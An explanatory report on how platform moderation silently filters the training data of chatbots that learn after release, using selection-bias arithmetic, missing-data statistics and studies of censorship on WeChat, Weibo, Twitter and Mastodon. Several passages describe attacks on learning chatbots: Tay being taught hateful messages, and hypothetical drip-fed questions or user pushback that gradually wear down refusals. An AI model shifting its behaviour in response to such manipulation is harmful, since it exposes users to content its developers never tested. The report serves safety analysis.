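# Platform moderation as a hidden training data filter for chatbots that learn after release

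## Chatbots that keep learning, and the platforms they learn on

In 2016, Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to send hateful messages. A related chatbot, XiaoIce, which Microsoft released in China in 2014, ran for years on platforms such as WeChat and Weibo without a comparable scandal. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who pointed out that the two bots operated in very different environments.

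Some chatbots keep learning after release from what people write to them or around them. The platforms where those people write block some messages, delete others and show some far more widely than the rest. Platforms do this to govern their users, but it also determines what the chatbots have to learn from. Moderation can therefore filter a chatbot's training data even when the chatbot's developer had no part in designing the moderation.

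### Four ways a released system can learn

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and each wrong prediction slightly adjusts the weights. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using example answers and scores for good and bad replies, until the model answers the way they want. Developers then usually freeze the weights, test the model and release it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). After that, the model learns nothing from its users until the developer trains a new version.

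Online learning, in the broad sense, is any process in which text or reactions gathered after release change how a system later behaves. It takes four main forms.

A developer can update the chatbot's weights, as Meta does commercially with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. Meta logs conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and thins out near-duplicates. Annotators compare replies, and Meta uses their preferences to train a scoring model, then trains the next chat model to score highly. Meta went through 15 versions this way, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, can release new weights as often as every five hours.

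Some research prototypes remove most of the steps between a user's messages and the model's weights. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations without ratings or annotators. Their method shows the model what the user wrote after a reply and checks whether each word of that reply becomes more or less likely. Training then favours the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. All four models scored higher afterwards on two standard tests of answer quality and instruction following. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had a model write down lessons from its own experience and then trained those lessons into its weights, though they tried this only on two simple text games.

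Whether weight updates are a commercial technique or an experimental one depends on whether one counts new versions that a developer trains, tests and then ships, as Meta and Cursor do. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues don't count them, and list weight updates as under research in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doesn't count them either, and holds that continual learning has not yet reached frontier models at scale. The distinction becomes slight when new versions ship every five hours, and it hardly matters to the question of what users' text does to a system.

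XiaoIce, a commercial chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, relied heavily on a growing database of messages paired with replies. Microsoft filled the database from social networks, forums and news comments, and after launch it added XiaoIce's own conversations. When a user wrote something, the system searched for similar earlier messages, retrieved up to 400 candidate replies and ranked them. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that XiaoIce's own conversations had supplied more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. By then they were the source of 70% of its responses, so one user's chat could shape the replies later users received. Chatbots now mostly generate their replies rather than retrieving them.

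A stored memory lets a system learn while its weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that memory features are already widely used in chatbot products. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for the company that makes the memory system they studied, tested a more ambitious kind with simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule for next time, in the form "when this happens, do that". Its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it was also given the correct solution after each failure. They also gave each of two models the rules that the other had collected, and both did better than they had without memory, so lessons learned by one system can help another without any retraining.

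Finally, a system can search live posts when it answers. *WeSearch* (2026) describes WeChat's search engine, which makes new documents searchable within minutes and retrains in rounds on recent queries and user feedback. This search engine is not a chatbot, but a chatbot that answers from such a search, as xAI's Grok does with posts on X, draws on whatever is on the platform at that moment.

### What platforms do to text

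A moderation regime is the set of rules and practices by which a platform, or a state acting through it, controls what users write and see. Some rules may come from the platform's community standards and some from the government. For example, Fortune (2016), writing about XiaoIce, noted that content the Chinese state considers politically sensitive faces censorship. The available actions are much the same everywhere, whoever sets the rules, and each affects a learning system at a different point.

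| What the platform does | Where it acts | What reaches the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a message before posting | Before anyone else, human or machine, can read it | Nothing, whichever way the system learns |
| Removes a post afterwards | After publication, following some delay | The post, if the system copied it in time |
| Suspends an account | On the writer | Nothing more from that person, including messages that would have broken no rule |
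| Withholds a post in one country | On readers in that country | The post, if the system collects it from elsewhere, but no reactions from that country |
| Ranks a post up or down | On the size of the audience | The same words, with more or fewer replies and reactions and a different place in search results |

Removal is the hardest of these to reason about, because its effect depends on how the system learns. If a post stays up for an hour, a live search that indexes new posts within minutes can show it to users for most of that hour, and the post's influence ends when the index drops it. A reply database that copied the post keeps it unless someone deletes the copy. A developer who collects training text once a week will probably never see it.

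Which actions affect a chatbot also depends on the kind of conversation. All five affect a chatbot that reads public posts. Ranking has little effect on a chatbot in a private one-to-one chat, though the platform can still block messages to it and suspend the people who send them.

### One message and three filters

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot that officials hid the number of people who died in a flood.

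One platform blocks messages containing the name of the flood, which is on its list of forbidden phrases. The chatbot's developer receives neither the message nor a record that someone tried to send it. This is an example of the environment filter, the effect of a moderation regime on what reaches a learning system whose developer did not design that regime.

On another platform, the message arrives and the developer stores it with the day's other conversations. Before training, the developer applies its own rules to the stored data and removes the message. Developer filters like this are an ordinary part of building these systems. Zhou and colleagues dropped conversation pairs with personal information, inappropriate content or spelling mistakes, and kept only replies that suited XiaoIce's persona, which for WeChat in China was a sympathetic 18-year-old girl. The memory system that Tablan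 and colleagues used has a safety filter that rejects malicious contributions before they are stored. In each case the developer wrote the rule, and can count what it removes and loosen it if it removes too much.

If the message also survives that stage, the system learns from it. Weeks later, another user asks about the flood, and the system produces an answer that repeats the claim. A final check, called an output filter, catches the answer and replaces it with a change of subject. Meta has such a filter, and its system automatically rejects both unsafe replies and unsafe prompts, according to Nie and colleagues. An output filter doesn't remove the claim from the weights or the database, so a differently worded question may still bring it out.

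Outsiders can have difficulty telling which filter is at work. Microsoft told Fortune that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics" for XiaoIce, but would not name the topics. The statement could describe a developer filter, an output filter or both. Any moderation of users' messages by WeChat and Weibo was in addition to Microsoft's filtering.

### What makes the filter hidden

A platform may publish its rules in full, but the environment filter is still hidden from the chatbot's developer, who did not choose it and keeps no record of what it removed. Reading the rules helps the developer understand what the platform intends to remove, but does very little to make up for the missing record. A rule against harassment, for example, does not show how many harassing messages people tried to send or how many the platform missed.

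Careful data work does not fix this, and may even make the filter harder to notice. Meta's team samples its training conversations to match either the original user traffic or a target mix it has set. It also caps any single character at 3% of the sample and takes at least 10% of the sample from the first turn of a conversation. These precautions are sensible, but the "original traffic" is what arrived after the platform had already acted on it, so a sample that matches it reproduces any gaps it has.

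A model can also fit that traffic too closely. A scoring model rated the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that the new version had overfitted to user traffic, meaning that it had learned the peculiarities of that traffic at the expense of more general patterns.

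Moderation is more hidden from some chatbot developers than from others. Meta owns the apps its characters run on, so its chatbot team could in principle ask the company's moderators what they remove. Microsoft ran XiaoIce on WeChat, another company's platform, and had much less information about what was removed.

### Why this is a security question

Suppose a developer reviews two years of logs and finds almost no attempts to teach its chatbot slurs. Users of that platform may rarely try, or they may try constantly while the platform blocks their messages and suspends their accounts before anything reaches the chatbot. The logs look the same in both cases, and the developer doesn't learn how the chatbot behaves when such attempts get through. A developer who takes the logs as proof that the system is robust may then move it to a platform with looser rules, or keep it where it is while the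 platform loosens its own. The chatbot would then receive, for the first time, hostile input that nobody built it to withstand.

The damage depends partly on how sensitive the learner is to small amounts of bad material. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, found that it can be very sensitive in simulations where small language models worked through shopping tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end up worse when failures made up a larger share of their training material (a rank correlation of −0.81). One version of the judge counted polite resignation as approval, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after a single night's training. The result applies only loosely here, because the models were tiny by current standards and failed purchases differ from hostile messages. Still,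 it suggests that a system trained nightly could go wrong before anyone has read the logs.

Platform moderation offers limited protection, though. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine an attacker who sends a long series of harmless-looking chemistry questions, each of which slightly shifts the system's readiness to refuse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a case without an attacker, in which users with legitimate reasons push back against refusals, the system learns that giving way satisfies them, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. Both cases are hypothetical, but moderation that looks for offensive posts would probably stop neither. It mostly blocks crude abuse like the kind Tay received. A developer's own filters may be good enough to block that abuse without the platform's help, in which case losing that help would change little. But a developer who has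 only ever worked behind the platform's filter can't know this without a test.

Hostile text is also harder to remove from some systems than others. A developer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. With XiaoIce, Microsoft could delete a bad pair from the reply database, but it had also trained a reply-generating network on that database, and deleting the pair would not change the network's weights until the next round of training.

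## How a filter changes what a learner sees: the arithmetic

How far a moderation regime changes a chatbot's training data depends on what people would write if nobody moderated them, and on how likely each message is to reach the system. Let p(x) be the share of messages of type x that people would write without moderation. A type can be as broad as "insults" or as narrow as a single sentence. Let s(x), the selection function, be the relative chance that someone writes a message of type x, that it survives moderation and that it reaches the learner. The share of type x in what the learner receives is then

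q(x) = s(x)p(x) / Σ s(y)p(y)

The sum runs over every type y, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to one.

Statisticians call q a weighted distribution. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the idea to Ronald Fisher's 1934 work. In one of Rao's examples, researchers study couples in which both partners carry the gene for albinism. They can recognise such a couple only if it has an albino child, so couples without one never enter the data, and their s(x) is zero. In another example, a survey measures family size by asking schoolchildren. A family with four children at school is four times as likely to be included as a family with one, so the survey counts too many large families.

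Only the ratios between values of s(x) matter. A platform that deleted 90% of all messages at random would leave the learner with less data but the same mixture.

### The four factors

The selection function is a product of four factors:

s(x) = still written × not blocked × not yet removed × how often shown

"Still written" is the chance that someone who would have written the message on an unmoderated platform also writes it on this one, where they might lose their account for it. The chance is zero for anyone the platform has already suspended. "Not blocked" is the chance that the platform accepts the message. "Not yet removed" is the chance that the message is still up when the learner reads it, which depends on the learner's timing as well as the platform's. "How often shown" is how often the learner comes across the message, divided by how often it comes across an ordinary one. It isn't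 a probability and can be far above one, as with the large families. In a private chat, which has no ranking, it is one for every message.

On a hypothetical platform, half the people who would have sent a certain insult still send it. The platform blocks 20% of those messages, has deleted half of the rest by the time the learner reads the platform, and shows the remaining ones half as often as ordinary posts. Then s(x) is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1. A platform that deters nobody, blocks nothing and ranks everything equally, but deletes 90% of such insults, also has an s(x) of 0.1. The two platforms give the learner the same data, but reading posts sooner would affect that data differently on each, because the learner would pick up insults that had not yet been deleted but still miss those that nobody had written.

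### A filter that removes 90% of abuse

Suppose people would write 1,000 messages without moderation, and 20 of them (2%) would be abusive. The platform removes 90% of the abusive messages and nothing else. The learner receives 2 abusive messages and 980 harmless ones, so the abusive share of its data is 2 in 982, or about 0.2%.

Real filters also remove harmless messages. Suppose the platform works from a list of forbidden words. Of the 20 abusive messages, 18 contain a listed word, and so do 40 harmless ones, whose writers were quoting an insult, reporting it or asking what it meant. The platform removes all 58. The learner now receives 2 abusive messages out of 942, which is still about 0.2%. A developer who tracked only the abusive share would see almost no difference between this filter and the more precise one, although the learner has lost every harmless use of the listed words. It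 has no examples from which to learn how to answer a user who says somebody called her one of those words. The remaining abuse has also changed, because neither message contains a listed word.

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) describes both errors in the word lists that developers apply to web pages. The lists miss harmful pages that use no listed word, and they flag harmless academic or explanatory ones. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured the loss for one widely used collection of web text, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, by comparing versions with and without the word list. The list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, and from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The removed documents were therefore more than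 three times as long on average as the ones that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The list also removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. A developer whose data has already passed through a platform's filter can't make this comparison, because it requires the unfiltered text.

A list meant to miss nothing will usually catch more harmless text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list for removing writing about AI or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. The list was designed to catch all 230 such documents in a labelled sample while removing less than 10% of the training data, and it also caught articles on science, software, biology and military affairs.

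A type of message makes up a smaller share of the data after filtering only if it survives less often than the average message, so a filter can remove harmful text and still increase its share. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality filter, trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia, that kept 85% of all sentences but 93.5% of the harmful ones. Since 0.935 divided by 0.85 is 1.1, the harmful share rose by about a tenth. A similar filter trained on a different collection kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones, which raised the harmful share by about a quarter.

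### Fast and slow learners

The arithmetic so far assumes that the platform finishes removing posts before the learner reads any. In practice, a learner may read a post before the platform takes it down. Of the posts that the platform will eventually remove, suppose the share still online halves every m hours after publication. A learner that reads posts d hours after publication then finds a share of 2^(−d/m) of them. With m = 1, a learner that reads posts as they are published finds all of them, and one that reads five hours later finds 1 in 32, or about 3%.

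The table applies this to the 1,000 messages from before, 18 of which the platform will eventually remove.

| Age of a post when the learner reads it | Abusive share if half the removable posts are gone after an hour | Abusive share if half are gone after a day |
|---|---|---|
| Just posted | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 hour | 1.11% | 1.95% |
| 5 hours | 0.26% | 1.76% |
| 1 week | 0.20% | 0.22% |

The amount of abuse a chatbot sees therefore depends on how soon it reads the posts. A chatbot that searches live posts gets the full 2%, while one that trains on week-old posts from the same platform gets 0.2%. A developer would learn little about the first chatbot by testing the second.

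The filter's effect depends on how old each post is when the system copies it, not on how often the system trains. A developer might retrain every five hours on whatever has appeared since the last round and is still up. Those posts range from minutes to nearly five hours old. With m = 1, the batch contains about 28% of the removable posts published in that time, not the 3% that would remain if they were all five hours old. If the developer copies each post as it appears, the batch contains all the removable posts, however long the developer waits before training.

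The formula assumes that a removable post is equally likely to disappear in any hour, however long it has already been up. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that this roughly fits platforms' records of illegal content, though at long delays more posts remain online than the formula predicts. The average time online ranged from about 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube.

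One likely reason is that automatic systems catch some posts at once, while others stay up until someone complains. Suppose half the removable posts have a half-life of an hour and the other half a half-life of a week. Half of the removable posts are then gone after about five and a half hours. A developer who used that figure as the half-life in the formula would expect 5% to remain after a day, but 45% would. The formula can therefore badly overstate how much protection a slow learner gets.

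A system that learns from reactions may also be a fast learner, even if its developer trains it much later, because a post may collect most of its likes and replies before anyone removes it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that Facebook posts from US news sources received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours.

### Data that is missing because of its content

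A developer who knew s(x) could work backwards from q(x) to p(x). The trouble is that the data that arrives doesn't contain s(x).

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases. Data is missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the data, as when a server crash destroys a tenth of all messages. Despite the name, data is missing at random if the loss depends only on things the analyst still has on record. For example, if a developer knows that an overloaded platform drops half of all messages sent in the evening, counting each surviving evening message twice corrects for the loss. Data is missing not at random if the loss depends on the missing content itself, as it does by design when moderation targets what people write.

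Three platforms could give a developer the same 980 harmless messages and 2 abusive ones. On the first, users wrote 2 abusive messages and the platform removed none. On the second, they wrote 20 and it removed 18. On the third, they wrote 200 and it removed 198. The developer cannot tell from the 982 messages alone which platform they came from.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved a general version of this. For any statistical model in which the loss of data depends on the missing content, there is another in which it does not, and which fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models differ only in what they imply about the data nobody saw. No test can confirm that data is missing at random, but *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that tests can sometimes refute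 that claim when several variables have gaps.

Economists had the same problem with wages. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977, published in a journal in 1979), Heckman considers data on women's pay, which exists only for women who have jobs. Having children affects whether a woman takes a job, so among employed women, children can seem to lower wages even if they have no effect on what employers offer. Heckman estimates each woman's chance of working from facts known about all the women, employed or not, and then adds a correction based on that chance to the wage equation. The simple version assumes that the unmeasured influences on working and on wages follow a joint normal distribution.

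A chatbot developer usually can't use this remedy, because it needs some record of the cases that dropped out. Heckman calls a sample censored if the analyst can estimate from it how likely each case was to be included, and truncated if the analyst can't. A developer behind an environment filter has a truncated sample. Even a count of removals, supplied by the platform, would let the developer tell the three platforms apart, since they removed 0, 18 and 198 messages. The count would not show whether the removed messages were abusive or only contained a listed word.

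Partial records can help correct for what a filter removes. Rao describes skulls from ancient graves in Africa, some intact and some broken. Researchers could measure brain capacity only in the intact skulls, but they could still measure the length, breadth or height of many broken ones. They used the intact skulls to work out how capacity depends on those dimensions, then estimated the capacity of the broken ones. In at least two collections the broken skulls had been larger on average, so the average for the intact skulls was too low, which researchers could not have learned from those skulls alone. A chatbot's equivalent of a broken skull might be a log that keeps the length, time and topic of each removed message but not its text.

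### What reweighting can repair

A developer who does learn s(x) can apply a standard correction. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) give each surviving example a weight equal to the average chance of selection divided by that example's own chance. In the 1,000-message example, the average chance is 0.982. Each surviving abusive message had a chance of 0.1 and gets a weight of 9.82, while each harmless one gets 0.982. The two abusive messages now count for 19.64 out of a total of 982, so their share is back to the original 2%.

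Reweighting can restore the original proportion of a type of message that moderation has made rare, but only if that type had some chance of getting through. If the platform had removed all 20 abusive messages, the correction would require dividing by zero, and there would be no abusive messages left to reweight.

Whether a type of message is rare or absent after filtering depends on how finely one divides the types. The word-list filter lets through a tenth of abusive messages, so abuse as a whole is only rare. But both messages that get through avoid the listed words, so counting each one ten times gives the learner ten times as much veiled abuse and still no slurs. A developer who sorts messages into "abusive" and "harmless" could apply the formula correctly, recover exactly 2%, and still have a chatbot that has never seen the most common kind of abuse on the open internet.

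Weighting causes trouble for very rare types of message even when some survive the filter. If a platform removes 99.9% of some kind of message, each one left must be weighted to represent a thousand, and any oddity in it counts a thousand times. The appendix to *Mandoline* (2021) describes this as a fall in the effective sample size, because a large dataset in which a handful of examples carry most of the weight is hardly more informative than the handful. The weights also have to be estimated. Cortes and colleagues do this by comparing the filtered sample with an unfiltered one, which a developer on somebody else's platform doesn't have.

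Large neural networks may also respond weakly to the weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected networks early in training, but the effect faded with further passes over the data if the network could separate the training examples perfectly. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) attributes the success of re-weighting to this early phase. A chatbot that trains only briefly on each day's messages might stay in that phase, but neither paper tested this.

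### When replies change what people write

The calculations so far treat p(x) as fixed, but a chatbot's p(x) changes because people respond to what the chatbot does. If it answers insults with jokes, some users will send more insults to get more jokes, and the next version will train on those messages.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the mathematics for systems that influence the data they learn from. Their example is a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining means finding the best model for D(θ), deploying it, collecting the new data and repeating the process. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining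 leaves it unchanged. A stable model can still be a bad one. For example, a rude chatbot could be stable if its users are rude in return.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the training objective is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and the data shifts little enough when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Chatbots' training objectives don't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. However, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that others have extended convergence results to neural networks.

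A platform's filter can stabilize this loop. Suppose users would send 2% abuse to a chatbot that had learned none, and that each percentage point of abuse in one round's training data leads users to write 1.2 points more in the next. Without a filter, the abusive share of what users write rises from 2% to 4.4%, then 7.3%, then 10.7%, and keeps climbing. With a filter that lets through a tenth of the abuse, it settles at about 2.3%. Moving the chatbot to a platform without the filter could therefore do more harm than the initial rise in the abusive share of its training data, from 0.2% to 2%, suggests.

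A chatbot's replies can also change who writes to it. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. On survey questions that divide the parties and that neither model had trained on, the two picked different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model family. If users then choose the model that suits them, each model's audience becomes more one-sided, and so does its next round of feedback. The researchers showed this full cycle only in a simulation, and the 90/10 split was deliberately extreme. In a smaller test, drawing both models' feedback from the general population cut their disagreement from 32% to 4%. Moderation that drives away one group of users might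 start a similar process, even if nobody chooses a model for its politics.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that a model's sampling error in one round also shifts the data for the next, so a developer who considers only the latest batch will be too confident about where the system is heading. Filtering probably makes this worse for rare types of message, because each round's estimate is based on so few of them.

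Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences its data. The proof requires a large enough penalty on extreme predictions and some part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, such as the real quality of a video whose viewing time it predicts. The model may change how common each type of input is by any amount, but the proof assumes that no type disappears. If a platform blocks a type of message completely, no amount of retraining gives the chatbot direct evidence about how to handle it. How it handles those messages then depends on earlier training and on whatever carries over from other messages.

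## Removed, blocked and never written: text the learner does not get

Researchers have measured parts of the selection function on real platforms. They know most about removal, because anyone who copied a post while it was up can see that it is gone. Blocking is harder to study, since outsiders have to guess which messages a platform would block and then try to send them. Messages that people decided not to write are the hardest to study.

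### Blocked before delivery

WeChat checks messages on its own servers and silently drops any that contain a forbidden phrase. *One App, Two Systems* (2016), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested WeChat group chats with 26,821 keywords that other Chinese apps had blocked. WeChat blocked 174, of which 96 referred to the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. WeChat's full list was probably longer, because the test could only find phrases in the sample.

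Nearly half of the 174 terms were combinations, which WeChat blocked only if all the parts appeared in one message. It blocked a harmless message in which the writer mentioned being a student, having a birthday on June 4 and reading a book about democracy movements.

The sample also included thousands of terms about sex, drugs, weapons and gambling, but WeChat blocked only one keyword of that kind, so its keyword filter in 2016 was mostly political. The tests provide little evidence about slurs and insults, but they are a reason not to assume that heavy censorship also keeps abuse from reaching a chatbot.

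WeChat blocked more in group chats than in one-to-one chats. When the researchers tested the whole sample in one-to-one chats in June 2016, WeChat blocked only the name of the Falun Gong religious movement, in two spellings. By August it had stopped blocking that too. A chatbot that talked to one person at a time would have received many messages that never reached a chatbot in a group.

WeChat filtered messages only from accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. The filter stayed on if the account's owner travelled or later switched to a foreign number. If two people in the same Toronto group chat typed the same censored sentence, a chatbot in the group would receive it only from the one who had signed up with a Canadian number.

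Citizen Lab later found that WeChat also scanned files that foreign accounts shared and added the ones it considered sensitive to the blocklist for Chinese accounts, according to The Star's *WeChat surveils international accounts to decide what to censor for Chinese users* (2020).

In 2013, WeChat notified senders when it blocked their messages, citing local laws. By June 2016, it notified neither the sender nor the recipient.

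### Removed after minutes, or after months

In *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013), Zhu, Phipps and colleagues timed removals on Weibo in the summer of 2012. They picked about 3,500 users whose posts Weibo had often deleted before, and checked their pages every minute for seven weeks. Of the 2.38 million posts they collected, 12.8% disappeared. An error code that only censorship produces showed that Weibo had deleted at least 4.5% of all posts collected. The other 8.3% included both users' own deletions and further censorship, which the researchers couldn't tell apart.

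Almost 30% of the deletions certainly made by Weibo came within half an hour of posting, 40% within an hour and about 90% within a day. A system that copied these users' posts an hour after publication would therefore have captured about 60% of the posts that Weibo deleted, and one that waited a day would have captured about 10%. The figures cover only unusually outspoken users in 2012.

Weibo also deleted older posts in batches. Early on 27 July 2012, when deaths in Beijing's rainstorms were the leading topic among deleted posts, it removed 44 posts containing the phrase "37 people" in a five-minute period. The posts were two to five days old and came from different users. Zhu and colleagues concluded that Weibo had searched for the phrase. Batch deletions like this don't fit the removal-delay formula.

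Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must report each moderation decision to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Truong and colleagues used it to estimate how long illegal content stayed up in 2024: 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. The estimates also varied widely by type of content.

| Type of illegal content | Average days online, YouTube | Average days online, TikTok |
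|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 12 | 10 |
| Defamation | 36 | 5 |
| Child endangerment | 88 | 1 |
| Privacy violations | 2,362 | 8 |

YouTube's overall average is so long mainly because 92% of its records concern copyright, for which the average was 276 days. The two platforms hardly differed on hate speech, which matters more than copyright for how politely a chatbot behaves, so their overall averages are a poor basis for a developer to choose between them.

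These records cover a very small part of moderation. Platforms classify more than 99% of what they act on as a breach of their own rules, whether or not it is also illegal. They may handle ordinary breaches much faster. TikTok, for example, reports that it removes about 94% of the content it takes down for rule violations within a day of publication.

The database also depends on what platforms choose to report. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion decisions that eight platforms reported for March to October 2024. TikTok reported 646 million and X only 628,000. X reported a delay of exactly zero, which would mean that it dealt with every post on the day it appeared. Truong and colleagues left out X's data because they found it suspicious. The date of a report also doesn't show when a post came down. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency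 Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found median delays of up to 30.9 days between decision and report.

Outside checks can give a very different picture from a platform's own reports. Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025), in *PoliTok-DE*, collected 743,588 TikTok posts about Germany's 2025 federal election and looked for them again 16 months after the vote. By then 39.7% were gone. Using TikTok's status codes, they attributed about a third of the losses, or 13.0% of all posts, to the platform. TikTok reports removing less than 1% of videos in any quarter. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 13.0% built up over more than a year, covers only political posts and includes some that TikTok had restricted by age or country rather than removed. But Ruiz and colleagues first collected each post four days after publication, so they missed everything TikTok had removed before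 then.

The other two thirds of the losses were posts that users had deleted or made private themselves. Transparency reports leave these out, but a chatbot that collects its data later still misses them. Posts mentioning the right-wing party AfD made up 42.6% of the collection but 49.8% of what disappeared, so they made up only about 38% of what was left. A chatbot trained on the remaining posts would learn from a record that understates how much people talked about the AfD during the campaign.

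Developers who use a platform's official research tools may have to wait days before their chatbots can learn from new posts. TikTok can take 48 hours to make a new video available through its tool, and Meta can take up to four days for posts from newly created accounts, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).

### Hidden in one country

When a government objects to a post that doesn't break Twitter's own rules, Twitter (now X) often hides the post only in that country. The post's data then includes a list of the countries where it is hidden. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021), in *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets*, searched a 1% sample of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020 for such lists. They found 583,437 withheld tweets and retweets from 155,715 users. Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia accounted for 98% of them. Most of the users appeared to live outside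 the country that had objected.

Governments withheld different kinds of tweets. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort withheld English-language tweets by the likely reason for hiding them. In Germany and France, the largest group was harmful content such as racism and hate speech. In India and Turkey, it was political content. Russia had the highest shares of commercial material, such as gambling and spam, and of tweets that fitted no category. The study leaves out tweets in Turkish, Hindi and Russian, so it probably misses much of what those governments most wanted to hide.

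The data therefore depends on where it is collected. Suppose two companies collect posts about Kashmir by reading Twitter as ordinary users do, one from Delhi and the other from Berlin. The company in Delhi misses posts withheld in India, many of them about the Kashmir dispute. The company in Berlin sees those posts but misses any withheld in Germany. Both could describe their data as "public tweets about Kashmir", and neither could tell from the data that posts were missing.

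Platforms determine a user's location in different ways. Citizen Lab noted that Twitter used the user's current location, whereas WeChat used the phone number given at registration. Moving a server to another country would change what a developer collects from Twitter, but not what they collect through a WeChat account registered with a Chinese phone number.

Elmas and colleagues avoided the problem because their data came from a feed that included withheld tweets and listed the countries where each was withheld. A developer with such a feed has a record of what each country's users could not see, which environment filters rarely provide.

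Even where a withheld post stays visible, fewer people react to it. Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025), in *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, followed 197 accounts that had been withheld in full. Their likes and retweets fell by about 25% and their daily gain in followers by about 90%, while similar accounts that had not been withheld lost far less. The withheld accounts kept posting, but somewhat less often. The losses were greatest when an account's main audience was in the country that had withheld it. Russian state media accounts that the EU blocked in March 2022 sometimes kept growing because their readers were outside the EU.

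### Thousands of rulebooks on one network

Mastodon is a social network made up of independently run servers whose users can follow one another. The company behind it runs two of them and cannot dictate rules to the rest, according to *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers* (Kollmann, 2026). *Federating Governance* (Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong, 2026) collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers and found that rules about harassment, hate speech and illegal content were the most common on both small and large servers. Servers still differ on explicit material. Some allow it behind a warning, some are dedicated to it and others forbid it, according to *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024).

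In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) ran 219,577 posts from 50 Mastodon servers through an automatic classifier. It rated 7.48% of them harmful overall and 19.43% on the worst server. A stricter threshold lowered these rates to 2.71% and 7.92%, but the worst server's rate was still nearly three times the overall rate. A developer who trained a chatbot on one server and assumed that the rest of Mastodon was similar could misjudge the share of harmful posts by that much.

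A server's administrators can also block other servers, which hides those servers' posts from its users. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) gathered 7,445 such blocks between April 2021 and May 2022. On Pleroma, a similar network that can exchange posts with Mastodon, *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (2021) found that 95.8% of users on blocked servers had shared nothing that a classifier rated harmful. A chatbot that reads posts through a server with many blocks misses what these users write, as well as what is written by the few whose posts were rated harmful.

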